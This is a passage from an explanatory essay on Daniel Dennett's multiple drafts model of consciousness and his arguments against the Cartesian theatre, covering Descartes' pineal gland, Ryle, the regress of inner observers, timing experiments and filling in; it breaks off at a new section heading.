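# Dennett's multiple drafts model and the Cartesian theatre: does consciousness have a central controller?

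## The idea of an observer and controller inside the brain

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher best known for his work on consciousness and free will. He spent much of his career arguing against a picture of the mind that comes naturally to most people, in which the eyes, ears and skin send information to one place in the brain, where an inner self looks it over and decides what to do. Dennett called this place the Cartesian theatre, after the French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650), and denied that brains contain one. In his alternative, the multiple drafts model, many processes in the brain interpret the world at the same time and continually revise those interpretations, and no single version counts as the official stream of consciousness.

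If Dennett was right that the brain has no central observer or controller, it is hard to say who has a person's experiences and makes her decisions, and it is natural to worry that nobody is left who could act freely. This worry is easier to assess with a clear description of the observer and controller he rejected.

### Descartes and the pineal gland

Descartes held that a human being has a body and a soul, and that the body is a machine. In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), he compared a living body to a watch with its spring wound and a dead one to a broken watch. He attributed many functions to the body alone, including producing heat and the breathing and walking that people do without thinking. He attributed only thought to the soul, but he used the word broadly enough to include sensations and feelings.

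Descartes thought that body and soul must affect each other somewhere, and he chose the pineal gland, a tiny organ deep in the brain. He took the nerves to be tubes containing fine threads and "animal spirits", which were very small, fast particles of matter. In his account, when an animal comes towards you, light from it forms an image in each eye, and movements in the optic nerves reproduce the two images on the inner surface of the brain. The spirits in the brain's cavities pass both images to the gland, where they merge into one. That single image acts directly on the soul, which then sees the animal's shape.

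In Descartes's account, commands go out through the same gland. When the soul wills the body to run, for example, its willing moves the gland, which pushes the spirits towards particular pores in the brain. From there they flow down the nerves to the muscles, which swell, shorten and pull the legs. He explained remembering in much the same way. When the soul wills to remember something, the gland leans one way and then another, driving spirits around the brain until they reach the traces it left.

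Even in Descartes's original version, the inner controller did not run everything, because some movements happened without the soul. If a friend thrusts a hand at your face in fun, your eyelids close even though you know he means no harm. Descartes concluded that the body's machinery shuts them without involving the will.

Descartes chose the pineal gland because we have two eyes and two ears, but we see one thing and hear one voice. In a letter of January 1640, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes and the Pineal Gland* quotes, he inferred that the paired impressions must unite in some part of the body before the soul considers them. Nearly every part of the brain comes in a left and a right version, but the pineal gland is single. The pituitary gland is also single, but he ruled it out because it lies outside the brain and cannot move.

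Descartes's anatomy was wrong even by the standards of his own time. He thought that the pineal gland hung in the middle of the brain's cavities, surrounded by small arteries. About fifteen centuries earlier, the Greek physician Galen had pointed out that the gland is attached to the outside of the brain and that the vessels around it are veins. In 1664, the English physician Thomas Willis added that animals with hardly any imagination or memory also have a fully formed pineal gland. The gland actually secretes melatonin, a hormone that chemists first isolated in 1958, and it does so in a daily rhythm.

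The premise that a single soul needs a single, unpaired organ outlasted the theory that this organ was the pineal gland. In 1712 the Italian physician Giovanni Maria Lancisi moved the seat of the soul to the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, partly because of this premise. Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French physician and materialist, rejected the premise in 1745, arguing that a single experience does not need a single seat. Dennett objects to the premise far more than to the choice of the gland.

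Descartes himself was more careful than the term "Cartesian theatre" suggests. He wrote that the soul belongs to the whole body but does its work "more particularly" at the pineal gland. In 1637 he warned against explaining sight as though we had "other eyes within our brain" to look at the picture there. But he was not consistent, since in his *Treatise of Man* the soul does "consider directly" the figures that the spirits trace on the gland. Scholars still disagree about what he believed. The encyclopedia lists a dozen readings, and on some of them body and soul do not act on each other at all. "Cartesian" is best taken as a label for an idea that his work made popular.

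### Ghosts, brains and little people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) defines dualism in the philosophy of mind as the theory that mind and body are fundamentally different kinds of thing. A long-standing problem for dualism is how something immaterial could move something physical, such as a gland. Descartes complained in 1646 that the most ignorant people could raise more such questions in a quarter of an hour than the wisest could deal with in a lifetime, and he admitted that he had not yet explained the union of soul and body.

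Materialism does away with the immaterial mind. Dennett (1989), in *The Origins of Selves*, summarized it as the idea that "the mind just is the brain". That does not explain what makes a particular brain state a pain or a belief. One answer is functionalism, which says that it depends on the job the state does, whatever the state is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mousetraps with diamonds. A diamond has to be carbon with the right crystal structure, while anything that does a mousetrap's job is a mousetrap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude example, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce worry, a wish for it to stop, and wincing or moaning. A creature with no human nerve cells could be in that state. Functionalism does not require materialism, since a soul might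 do the same job, but most people who find it attractive are materialists. Dennett's theory of consciousness is functionalist, which is why critics complain that it explains everything experience does but leaves out experience itself.

Dennett's teacher Gilbert Ryle had attacked dualism in a different way. In *Descartes' Myth*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) called it "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine", a label he openly meant as abuse. He thought it rested on a category mistake, which means putting something in the wrong class of things. His example is a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The University is the way the things he has already seen are organised, so there is no further building to show him. Ryle thought dualists make the same mistake about the mind. They see a person thinking,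 joking and doing long division, and they look for something extra behind these activities, an "interior governor-engine" that drives the bodily engine by means nobody can describe.

Dennett first read Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* as an undergraduate in 1960 and ranked it among the most original works of philosophy of its century. But he thought it was incomplete because, as he wrote in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Ryle asked what people do and said almost nothing about how their brains make this possible.

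Dennett wrote in 1989 that once people gave up the soul, they drifted towards the view that the self must be some node or module in the brain, a "Central Headquarters" directing all the subsidiary departments. Philosophers call such an inner agent a homunculus, Latin for "little man". Very few people believe in a literal homunculus. The idea usually enters through an innocent-sounding claim, such as that the visual system builds a picture and then passes it to awareness. If awareness has to look at the picture and understand it, the claim assumes an intelligent observer inside the brain, whose own seeing also needs explaining.

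### Place, observer and controller

Descartes' account includes three separate things: a place where experience happens, an observer and a controller. The place is the pineal gland, which impressions must reach before the soul can perceive anything by means of them. The soul is the observer, which receives what the gland delivers. The soul is also the controller. Descartes described its acts of will as "absolutely within the soul's power", and it steers the body by moving the gland. The three can look like a single idea because he combined observer and controller in one soul and located it at one gland.

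The ideas of a central place, an observer and a controller can easily be separated. A neuroscientist might hold that information becomes conscious when it reaches a certain region of the brain, without supposing that an observer there looks at it. Someone else might believe in an observer that controls nothing. Dennett likened the traditional self to a ghost that owns and controls its body as you own and control your car, but one can also imagine the ghost as a passenger who feels the car move and doesn't steer it. A controller without an observer is more ordinary. A thermostat runs a heating system without feeling the cold, and a brain could in principle send all its decisions through one circuit whose workings nobody feels.

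So an argument against a central place in the brain, a central observer or a central controller does not necessarily count against the other two. Even if there is no region that information must reach to become conscious, some region may still settle what the body does next. And even if a person's decisions have no central source, someone may still be having her experiences. Dennett rejected all three ideas, often together. The summary he quoted in his *Précis of Consciousness Explained* (1993) denies a "central Headquarters", a Cartesian theatre and a "Central Meaner" (an inner author who knows what the person means before she speaks) in a single sentence. But he needed different arguments and evidence for each denial, and some are much stronger than others.

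### Dennett's texts and his method

Dennett wrote about free will both before and after his main work on consciousness. *Elbow Room* (1984) defends compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. *Consciousness Explained* (1991) is the main statement of the multiple drafts model. *Time and the Observer* (1992), a long journal article he wrote with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne, is its technical companion and covers the timing of experience. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett returned to free will and asked how evolution could have produced creatures that have it.

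The unusual structure of *Consciousness Explained* accounts for some of the quarrels over it. Part I sets out a method and Part II builds the model, but Dennett does not take up the terms that philosophers of mind normally begin with until Part III. He explained two years later that he had thought a direct attack on those terms was bound to fail, so he had asked readers to set them aside for a few hundred pages. Some readers could not do this, and the philosopher Ned Block found the early parts "exasperatingly elusive".

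The distinction between content and vehicle recurs in these texts. The content is what a representation represents, and the vehicle is the physical thing or event that does the representing. The two need not share properties. Dennett and Kinsbourne give the example of someone who shouts the words "softly, on tiptoe" at the top of his lungs.

The other is a method called heterophenomenology, meaning the study of someone else's experience. The experimenter works out what people believe about their experience from what they say, and treats those beliefs as data that any theory must explain, without assuming that they are true. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) admitted that this can be "somewhat creepy", because if you run into his laboratory shouting that the building is on fire, he writes down that subject S believes the building is on fire.

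Dennett claimed that psychologists already worked this way. The philosopher Alvin Goldman disagreed, saying that researchers rely heavily on what their subjects report from introspection. Dennett answered with an experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler (1971), who showed people pairs of line drawings and asked whether the two were views of the same object. Most people say they solve the problem by turning one of the figures in their imagination. Shepard and Metzler checked this by timing the answers, and found that the time rose in a straight line with the angle between the figures, as if practised subjects were turning an image at about 60 degrees per second. The timings did not settle whether anything like an image was turning, and other psychologists soon proposed different explanations for them.

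David Chalmers, a philosopher who thinks Dennett's approach misses something about consciousness, prefers to believe people's reports of their experiences unless there is a specific reason to doubt them. He conceded that this rules no experiment in or out. It affects whether the results are treated as evidence of experience itself or of people's beliefs about it. Joseph Levine had made the same point in 1994, insisting that experiences are the primary data. Dennett replied that if you have experiences you don't believe you have, they are as inaccessible to you as to the experimenter, and if you believe in experiences you don't have, the belief is what needs explaining. This seems right as advice about collecting data, but it does not show that there is nothing to experience beyond beliefs about it, the claim his critics most want to dispute.

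The method is useful here because it lets an experimenter take descriptions of the theatre seriously as reports. Suppose a woman says that sights and sounds reach her together on something like an inner screen, where she watches them. The experimenter can accept all of this as an account of how things seem to her and still investigate whether her brain contains such a screen.

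## The Cartesian theatre and the arguments against it

The woman's brain would contain something like her inner screen if sights and sounds had to reach one place in it before she could be conscious of them. In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett defined the Cartesian theatre as a place "arrival at which is the necessary and sufficient condition for conscious experience". If her brain had such a place, she would experience everything that reached it and nothing that did not.

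Dennett and Kinsbourne wrote that, on the theatre model, the timing of events inside the privileged place determines "subjective order", the order in which a person experiences things. If information about a flash arrives there before information about a bang, the person experiences the flash first. Cartesian materialism is the view that the brain contains such a place, but without a soul in it. Dennett described it as belief in "a crucial finish line or boundary somewhere in the brain".

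Many parts of the brain combine signals from different sources, as the visual areas do with signals from the two eyes, but that alone does not make any of them a theatre. Dennett makes three arguments against the theatre, which people often treat as one. The first is about the observer who is supposed to sit in it, the second is about where in the brain it could be, and the third is about the order in which things arrive there.

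### The regress of observers

Spelled out, the argument behind Descartes's warning about eyes inside the brain runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a person sees a dog because her brain displays a picture of the dog to an inner observer.
2. The display explains her seeing only if the inner observer sees the picture.
3. If all seeing works this way, the inner observer needs a display and an observer of its own, and so does that observer, without end.
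4. No brain contains an endless series of observers, and even an endless series would never explain what seeing is.

So at least some seeing must happen without an inner observer, and we then have no obvious reason to put one between the woman and the dog.

The regress would stop if the inner observer understood what it sees through some basic power that needs no explanation, as Descartes thought the soul did. Dennett instead divided the observer's work among simpler parts. One part of the brain might respond to edges, another to movement and another to resemblances with dogs the woman has met before. None of these parts understands as much as she does. Each can be divided again, until the parts only switch on when their neighbours do.

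Two critics thought that meaning must ultimately come from a self. In *Living on the Edge*, Dennett (1993) replied by comparing this kind of regress to the ancestry of mammals. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, which seems to imply an infinite line of mammals, but the line runs back through creatures that are less and less like mammals, and there was no first mammal. An observer can likewise consist of parts that are less and less like observers. But then nothing inside the woman takes in the whole scene on her behalf, as the inner observer was supposed to do.

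Scientists still use the regress argument, sometimes too freely. *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* (2025) uses it against the theory that the nervous system predicts what a movement will feel like. The paper argues that something would have to interpret the prediction, something else would have to interpret that interpretation, and so on. But a circuit could subtract the predicted signal from the actual one and pass on the difference without understanding either. The regress begins only when the inner part needs the same abilities we wanted to explain in the whole person.

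Fields, Albarracin and colleagues (2025) accept this limit in *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?*, although their theory openly uses inner screens. It treats a person as a system of components separated by informational boundaries, and identifies experience with what is encoded on a boundary. Seeing involves the boundary with the outside world, but imagined scenes come from within, so the theory also needs internal boundaries. Fields and colleagues agree that an inner observer with its own copy of the person's concepts would make the theory circular, so they require the same concepts to serve for both seeing and imagining. This condition is hard to meet. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* (2023) warns that in nested models of this kind, the innermost layer can become a viewer of all the others.

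The regress is a good argument against an inner observer, but it does not apply to a Cartesian materialist who believes only in a central place. Dennett needs another argument to rule out that view.

### The missing place

If everything a person experiences had to pass through one brain region, that region would need input from all the senses, memory and imagination. Anatomists know of no such region. In *A Defence of Cartesian Materialism*, O'Brien and Opie (1999) defend a version of the view Dennett attacked, but even they regard it as a commonplace that there is no good evidence for a single seat of consciousness.

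This is evidence against the theatre, but not proof. *Time and the Observer* appeared in 1992 with comments from other researchers. The neurologist Antonio Damasio supported the paper on anatomical grounds, while the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet pointed out that experiments had not yet excluded a single locus. In their reply, *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) called Damasio's anatomy a valuable antidote to Libet's claim but conceded that it did not refute it. Failure to find a single locus becomes stronger evidence as the search becomes more thorough, but it never shows that such a locus is impossible.

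Another commentator, Teghtsoonian, argued that the brain must have a central monitor because people can compare experiences from different senses. For example, they can adjust a tone until it seems as loud as a light is bright. Dennett and Kinsbourne agreed that information from both senses has to reach the same physical system, but said that this system is the brain itself. They pointed out that people can also compare falling in love with catching a disease, and nobody infers that the brain has a module for that. In their view, a richly connected brain can assemble what it needs to make a comparison when the need arises.

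The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raised a different objection to the argument in 2007. Dennett did not think that activity in the retina is conscious in itself, or that the signals running down the spinal cord to the muscles are. Schwitzgebel argued that Dennett must therefore also believe that consciousness happens somewhere in between. Dennett's disagreement with the Cartesian materialist then seems to be about how large the centre is, which does not sound like a deep philosophical difference.

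One answer is that a lot of unconscious activity happens in this large middle region too, so arrival there is not sufficient for experience and the region is not a theatre by Dennett's definition. But Schwitzgebel thought that a sensible Cartesian materialist would count only the right kind of activity in the region as conscious, since neurons keep firing in dreamless sleep. That seems fair, though it makes the region itself much less important. If the kind of activity is what matters, that activity could happen in many places, and a map of the brain's connections will not settle whether there is a moment at which it makes something conscious.

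### The finish line

Dennett's argument about timing is meant to work even if the theatre is spread out. He illustrated it with an example from the German psychologist Ernst Pöppel. Light from an event across a room reaches your eyes almost instantly, while sound travels at about 340 metres per second and takes about 29 milliseconds to cover 10 metres. But the eye takes longer than the ear to produce nerve signals. When people press a button as soon as they notice something, they respond to a sound 30 to 40 milliseconds sooner than to a light. At about 10 metres, which Pöppel called the "horizon of simultaneity", this head start roughly cancels out the sound's delay in the air.

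If someone drops a plate 3 metres away from you, the sound reaches your ears about 9 milliseconds after the light reaches your eyes. But your body processes the sound 30 to 40 milliseconds faster than the light, so it finishes processing the sound 21 to 31 milliseconds earlier. If the plate falls 30 metres away, the sound takes about 88 milliseconds to reach you, and your body finishes processing the light 48 to 58 milliseconds before the sound.

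In this calculation, finishing means pressing a button. A reaction time covers the whole route from the sense organ to the finger, so it does not show where along the route the person became conscious of anything. If we instead measured when signals reach the first visual and auditory areas of the brain, the difference might not be 30 to 40 milliseconds, and the horizon would then lie at another distance. It might move again if people answered by speaking. The theatre model requires one of these measurements to be the right one.

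The general argument has four steps.

1. The brain processes any two events, A and B, in several places, along routes that take different amounts of time.
2. Information about A can therefore reach one place before information about B, while information about B reaches another place before information about A.
3. The order of arrival can fix the order of experience only if one of these places is the one that counts.
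4. Nothing about the places or what happens in them makes one of them the one that counts.

It follows that no order of arrival is, as such, the order in which the person experienced A and B.

The neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod and his colleagues found that people begin to respond to a stimulus at different times depending on whether they respond with the hand or the voice. Dennett and Kinsbourne thought this was incompatible with a single place of decision. But a single central stage could produce the difference by sending its commands to the hand by a faster route than to the mouth. The result counts against a single stage only if the difference is too large for the routes to explain.

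Jeannerod's group had suggested that the hand responds before the person is conscious of the stimulus and that the voice reports the conscious experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne replied that the manual task was easier, because the hand only had to adjust a movement already under way, while the voice had to produce an arbitrary word. If the experimenters had asked for an easy vocal response and an arbitrary manual one, the voice might have been faster. They wrote that "there is nothing to know" about whether people became aware of the stimulus before or after they spoke.

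Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step of the argument. To make it plausible, Dennett and Kinsbourne asked when exactly the British Empire learned of the truce that ended the War of 1812. British representatives signed it on 24 December 1814, but British troops who had not heard about it fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks later. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that even if historians established when each official and general got the news, they could say only that the Empire found out some time between 24 December and mid-January, because the Empire was nothing over and above its people and institutions. They thought that a person is likewise nothing over and above the processes in her nervous system, so once we know when each process received the information, there is no further question about when she did.

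A natural reply is that the British Empire counted as informed when the news reached London. The comparison therefore persuades only someone who already doubts that the brain has a comparable centre. The absence of an anatomical centre is one reason to doubt it, but Dennett and Kinsbourne admitted that this reason is not conclusive.

Another commentator, Clark, argued that science might still discover a property that a content must have to be conscious, and that the times when contents acquired it would put a person's experiences in a definite order. Dennett and Kinsbourne called this "property K" and demanded an independent reason to treat the onset of K as the onset of consciousness. Brain recordings could show when K began, but not that K was consciousness. People's reports can't help, because they come after the brain has finished all the processing whose order is in question. Dennett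 and Kinsbourne's own candidate for K was membership of whatever activity temporarily dominates the cortex, which has no sharp beginning. In some later theories, however, contents do cross a threshold when they become conscious.

The demand for an independent reason is fair, but Dennett and Kinsbourne were too confident that nobody could meet it. Suppose K was present whenever people clearly saw something and absent whenever they clearly missed it, across thousands of cases in which nobody disputed the timing. Researchers would then have some reason to rely on K in the disputed cases too. Dennett could reply that extending K to those cases was merely a decision about how to use the word "conscious", but whether he was right would depend on how much else K explained.

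O'Brien and Opie attack the fourth step more directly. They propose that a content becomes conscious as soon as any part of the brain explicitly encodes it. Dennett accepted that these events, which he called content fixations, have precise times and places. If O'Brien and Opie are right, we could order a person's experiences by when her brain first encoded each content, without needing a central place.

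O'Brien and Opie's proposal is hard to accept because most cognitive scientists think the brain encodes far more than anyone is conscious of. O'Brien and Opie accept that this is true if the brain manipulates symbols, as a conventional computer does. They think they can avoid this conclusion if the brain works as connectionists say it does, through networks of simple units operating in parallel. Their proposal would also have to account for illusions such as colour phi, in which a spot seems to change colour before the second colour has appeared. Still, it shows that Dennett's fourth step depends on how brains represent things, which reasoning about finish lines alone cannot establish.

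### Does anyone believe in the theatre?

Several philosophers, including Ned Block, Sydney Shoemaker and Michael Tye, complained that Dennett was attacking a view nobody held. Dennett agreed that hardly anyone in cognitive science would admit to believing in a central theatre, but replied that people who reject the theatre when asked about it go on to assume it in their theories. Dennett and Kinsbourne quoted the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who observed in 1976 that a popular approach to attention let psychologists feel they had finally pinned consciousness down "to a box in a flow chart". Damasio went further, saying that the idea of the theatre informs virtually all research on mind and brain, explicitly or implicitly.

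An accusation like this has to be proved separately against each theorist. Tye objected that he could believe in felt experiences, as something more than judgements, without believing that they all occur in one place. Dennett answered that Tye would still have to distinguish the processes that are felt from those that are not, and that this would require a special medium in the brain that information must enter to become conscious. Dennett allowed that the medium "might be anatomically spread around".

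O'Brien and Opie noticed how much this concession changed Dennett's target. He had begun by attacking the idea of a central place, and he was now attacking any view on which contents become conscious at exact times and places. Far more people hold such a view, which weakens the straw-man complaint. But only the argument about the finish line, the most disputed of his three, applies to this broader view. The anatomical evidence does not count against a medium that is spread throughout the brain, and the regress does not count against a medium that nobody looks at.

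Some scientists defend a view close to the Cartesian theatre. Riddle and Schooler (2024), in *Hierarchical consciousness*, describe the brain as a hierarchy of "observer windows", each of which combines information from smaller and faster windows below it. They place unified consciousness, "a single theater", at the top. They know Dennett's criticism well, and call their version a "Cartesian Multiplex" because the lower windows have theatres too. They also compare the mind to a supervisor who observes detailed representations and issues abstract commands, which brings back the observer and the controller as well as the theatre.

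Whether the regress argument defeats their model depends on how literally they mean this. If the top window "observes" the others only by combining their signals, it needs no little person inside it. If it has to understand what they show, we need to explain how, and Riddle and Schooler leave open what mechanism processes the information. Their model shows that Dennett's target is more than a caricature, although one model does not show that the picture is as widespread as Damasio thought.

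### How much a blurred boundary proves

The British philosopher Michael Lockwood defended Cartesian materialism in 1993. He argued that nothing Dennett had said required abandoning it, and that Dennett's theory did not adequately account for qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. For Lockwood, the mystery of consciousness began long before language or culture, with the simplest creature that "actually feels something" when you stick a pin in it. On this view, a feeling does not depend on anyone's ability to report it, so it could begin at a definite moment even if no report or experiment could reveal when.

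In his reply, Dennett questioned whether Lockwood had a clear idea of the difference between reacting and feeling. He cited the philosopher Kathleen Akins, who had studied what neuroscientists knew about bats. The subsystems in a bat's nervous system would support many stories about what is going on in it, and Dennett saw no reason to suppose that one of them is the story of what it is like to be the bat. He said that in people, one story has a special status at any time only because it is the one the person would tell if asked. But he took it as settled that there is no principled way to say when human consciousness begins. Lockwood had no reason to find this convincing, since he had denied that Dennett's arguments established it.

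Schwitzgebel's main objection was almost the opposite of Lockwood's. He agreed that experience has no sharp boundaries at the scale of tenths of a second, but he denied that anything radical follows. He imagined an elephant and an acrobat coming on stage from opposite sides of a real theatre. The elephant's trunk appears first, and its tail follows 600 milliseconds later. The acrobat's leading foot appears 200 milliseconds after the trunk, and his other foot 150 milliseconds after that. The elephant is first if we go by when the first part appears, but the acrobat is first if we go by when the whole body is on stage. Nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about what happens on stage apart from the stories people tell about it.

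Dennett and Kinsbourne had claimed little more than this in their response to the commentators. They called themselves realists about conscious experiences, which they regarded as events with times and places "within the appropriate limits of precision". In their view, only questions that demand more precision have no answer. They also accepted that the brain can take up to several hundred milliseconds to settle what a person perceives. If a man hears the doorbell and smells burning toast five seconds later, any plausible finish line will give the same order, and there is a fact about which he experienced first.

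Even if the argument about the finish line succeeds, it shows only that experiences lack exact starting times. *Consciousness Explained* makes the much stronger claim that no single version of events is the official stream of consciousness. To support that claim over spans of seconds or minutes, Dennett needed to explain how the brain produces different versions and what happens to them.

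## What the multiple drafts model claims

Suppose a woman is reading when the hall clock begins to strike five. She notices the sound only at the fourth stroke, but can still count the three she missed. Dennett discussed a case like this in *Consciousness Explained*, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Multiple Drafts* (2004). He imagined a puzzled reader asking how anyone could remember hearing a sound she had not been conscious of. If her brain had a theatre, the question would have one of two answers. Either the first three strokes entered the theatre as they sounded, and she heard them without paying attention, or they entered only when she noticed the fourth. Dennett thought neither had to be true, and the multiple drafts model is his account of what happened instead.

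### Drafts and revisions

The model starts with content fixations, events in which some part of the brain registers a piece of information. When the clock first strikes, one group of cells may register the pitch of the sound and another its direction, while the areas she is using to read continue processing the sentence. These events happen in parallel, each at its own place and time in the brain.

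In Dennett's view, the brain needs to make each discrimination only once. As soon as part of a listener's brain has registered that a sound came from the hall, that information can turn her head or affect how she hears the next sound. It doesn't have to reach a central audience that would register the direction again.

Over the next few hundred milliseconds the contents change. A thud from the hall might at first be interpreted as a door closing, and as the first stroke of a clock only once another thud follows. Dennett called the result "something rather like a narrative stream". The resemblance is only partial because at any moment the brain holds many fragments of narrative, or drafts, in different places and at different stages of revision. Many have a brief effect and fade, and some have no effect. A few last long enough to show up in what the person says.

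Dennett compared this to email's effect on academic publishing around 1990. An article used to have a clear publication date, with editing before it and printed corrections after it. Once authors began emailing drafts to each other and revising them as comments came in, several versions could circulate at once, and an article could have most of its influence before any journal printed it. Choosing one version to call the published text would be arbitrary.

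The drafts metaphor implies an author, and a commentator named Salter asked what controls the editing in the brain. Dennett and Kinsbourne (1995), in a reply also titled *Multiple Drafts*, answered that the editing needs no supervisor. Signals from the senses travel up through the brain's circuits, and feedback from circuits shaped by experience, expectation and context travels down and revises them. Salter had suggested that this revision takes about 200 milliseconds on average, but Dennett and Kinsbourne refused to treat the figure as a constant, since an expected event might need less editing than an ambiguous one.

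Another commentator, Glicksohn, assumed that later drafts are more advanced than earlier ones. Dennett and Kinsbourne thought this brought back the idea of a climb towards a summit where consciousness happens. They replied that at any time, as many drafts are decaying as advancing. Drafts do compete, and one beats the others for a while, but never permanently, because people can keep reinterpreting their memories indefinitely. A losing draft may also keep affecting what a person does, even if she can't recall it.

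The model departs from the theatre, as Dennett and Kinsbourne described it in *Time and the Observer*, in three ways.

1. In the theatre, discriminations come together in one place. In the multiple drafts model, they remain spread out across the brain and across time.
2. The theatre model adds a stage at which the brain lines up the results from all the senses and presents them for judgement. The multiple drafts model has no such stage, because the discriminations have already done the judging.
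3. In the theatre, the timing of events in the privileged place fixes the order of experience. In the multiple drafts model, every discrimination has a definite time, but none of these times fixes the order in which things seem to happen.

Dennett offered the drafts as a model of conscious events themselves, not of what the brain does before consciousness begins. Mangan objected that the drafts turn out to be mostly unconscious processes. In *Caveat Emptor*, Dennett (1993) replied that Mangan had missed what was new in the theory. Many psychologists already believed that parallel unconscious processes send their results to a later, conscious stage, but Dennett denied that there was such a stage.

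Dennett asked his critics to imagine three horses, Able, Baker and Charlie, galloping round a track. The lead changes several times, then the horses slow to a walk and go back to the stable. A spectator could record which horse was ahead at every pole, but nobody could say who won, because the track has no finish line. The example shows that a question can lack an answer even when we know everything about the events it concerns. But his critics doubted that the brain resembles this track more than an ordinary racecourse, and the example does not show that it does.

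### What a probe does

In Dennett's model, no draft is the official one, and the woman ends up with a single story about the clock because of a probe. A probe can be a question, an instruction to press a button or, in her case, her own wish to know the time. Probes at different moments produce different accounts. If her husband had asked "What was that?" after the first stroke, she might have answered "The clock" and counted from the beginning. If nobody had asked her anything until bedtime, she might have said she never heard it strike.

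Dennett warned that probing the stream of consciousness early disturbs it, while waiting too long may leave no narrative to find. *Multiple Drafts* illustrates the danger of early probing using the "cutaneous rabbit", an illusion in which taps at a few spots on the arm feel like a series of evenly spaced hops. According to the post, if people have to press a button as soon as they feel the second tap, the illusion never develops, and they correctly report that the second tap landed in the same place as the first.

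Dennett concluded from cases like these that there are "no fixed facts about the stream of consciousness" apart from particular probes. The cases alone do not establish this. A cold thermometer slightly cools the water it measures, but the water already had a temperature. A commenter on the blog post made a similar objection, and the post's author replied that we may accept that there is no fact of the matter if our best theory implies it. That is reasonable, but then the support has to come from the rest of the theory rather than from the probes.

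Dennett did not always keep to this conclusion. He discussed drivers who arrive with no memory of the last few minutes on the road. He thought they could have given some details of the traffic if asked at the time, and he described their state as "rolling consciousness with swift memory loss". This sounds like a claim that the drivers were conscious of the traffic and then forgot it. But nobody asked them, so on his stricter view there should be no such fact.

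The clock example doesn't settle the matter either. Psychologists have long thought that the brain keeps a record of recent sounds for a few seconds, whether or not the person was attending to them. The woman may have consciously heard the first three strokes, or her record of them may have been unconscious until she consulted it. Her correct count is consistent with both accounts, and also with Dennett's view that there is no fact about which is true. The example therefore makes his view easier to imagine but gives little reason to believe it.

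### Finding out without filling in

When the woman counts back, it may seem to her that she is listening to the strokes again, as if her brain were playing a recording. Dennett thought people wrongly infer from experiences like this that if something seems continuous, colourful or detailed, the brain must contain something with those properties, and must "fill in" whatever the senses left out.

*Filling in Versus Finding Out* (Dennett, 1992) describes three ways to store a coloured picture of a parrot. A photographic slide uses dye, so colour represents colour. A bitmap divides the picture into tiny squares and gives each one a number that stands for its colour. A colour-by-numbers drawing outlines each region and gives it a single number. All three record which parts of the parrot are the same colour, although two of them contain no colour. Dennett thought the brain could use its own version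 of colour-by-numbers without turning the numbers back into colours. It would have to do that only if someone inside were going to look at the result.

Dennett applied the same reasoning to movement. If a spot seems to a person to move smoothly across a screen, her brain represents smooth movement, but it need not produce a series of pictures showing the spot at each point on its path. His counterexample is the sentence "The moon goes round the earth in an elliptical orbit", which represents continuous motion without being continuous itself.

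Dennett's best-known illustration is wallpaper with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. Only the centre of your vision is sharp enough to tell Marilyn from a Marilyn-shaped blob, and you don't look directly at every portrait. Yet you seem to see hundreds of Marilyns, not a few surrounded by blobs. He argues that the brain identifies one or a few of them, gets no evidence that the others are different, and labels the whole region "more Marilyns". On this account, the brain represents that there are hundreds of portraits without forming a separate image of each one.

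The blind spot works in a similar way. Each eye has an area without receptors, where the optic nerve leaves the retina, and it is wide enough to hide ten full moons in a row. Yet you notice no hole when you look at a plaid cloth. Dennett thought this is because no part of the brain has ever had the job of receiving information from that area, so nothing registers that the information is missing. This would take less processing than filling in the missing plaid, which is what many writers say the brain does. In Dennett's view, people wrongly treat the lack of a signal about the gap as a signal that there is no gap.

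Dennett admitted that some of this is open to experiment. In an illusion called neon colour spreading, bright red lines make a ring-shaped area look pink although no pink light comes from it. The brain might attach one label to the whole ring, or it might code every point in it as pink. Dennett called this "a good empirical question" and said he would be impressed if the colour spread slowly outwards from the lines. Bachmann (1998), in *Filling-in as a within-level propagation may be an illusion*, suggested that finding out about the world may well include a kind of neural filling in. This would be compatible with Dennett's main claim that no inner viewer needs the result. The two issues are easy to confuse, and the commentary *Dennett versus Gibson* (1998) argued that Pessoa and his colleagues had misinterpreted some of what Dennett said about filling in.

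The woman who remembers the clock can count the strokes she missed. A label such as "more strokes" would not give her that number, just as "more Marilyns" does not give the number of portraits on the wall. Her brain must therefore have kept either a running total or separate traces of the strokes. Dennett's theory allows both, so this is again a question that only experiments could settle.

Dennett wrote that the rich detail of the visible world is available to us but does not enter our minds. The philosopher Fred Dretske objected that our experience of the detail stops when we close our eyes, so the detail can't be only in the world. In *Get Real* (1994), Dennett replied that an experience of great detail need not be a greatly detailed experience. This seems right. Closing your eyes also cuts you off from the detail outside, so both views predict that the experience will stop.

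A harder objection concerns the judgements that Dennett put in place of the inner picture. He held that nothing "really seems" to be the case to a person over and above her judging that it is. Thompson (1999), in *Filling-in*, argued that seeing something as pink differs from visually judging that it is pink. Illusions support him, because two lines can still look unequal after you have measured them and judged them equal. Dennett could say that one part of the brain judges them unequal while the person as a whole does not. But then the visual system can make a judgement that the person rejects, and it is no longer obvious how such a judgement differs from the visual experience Thompson wanted to keep.

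### Competing words

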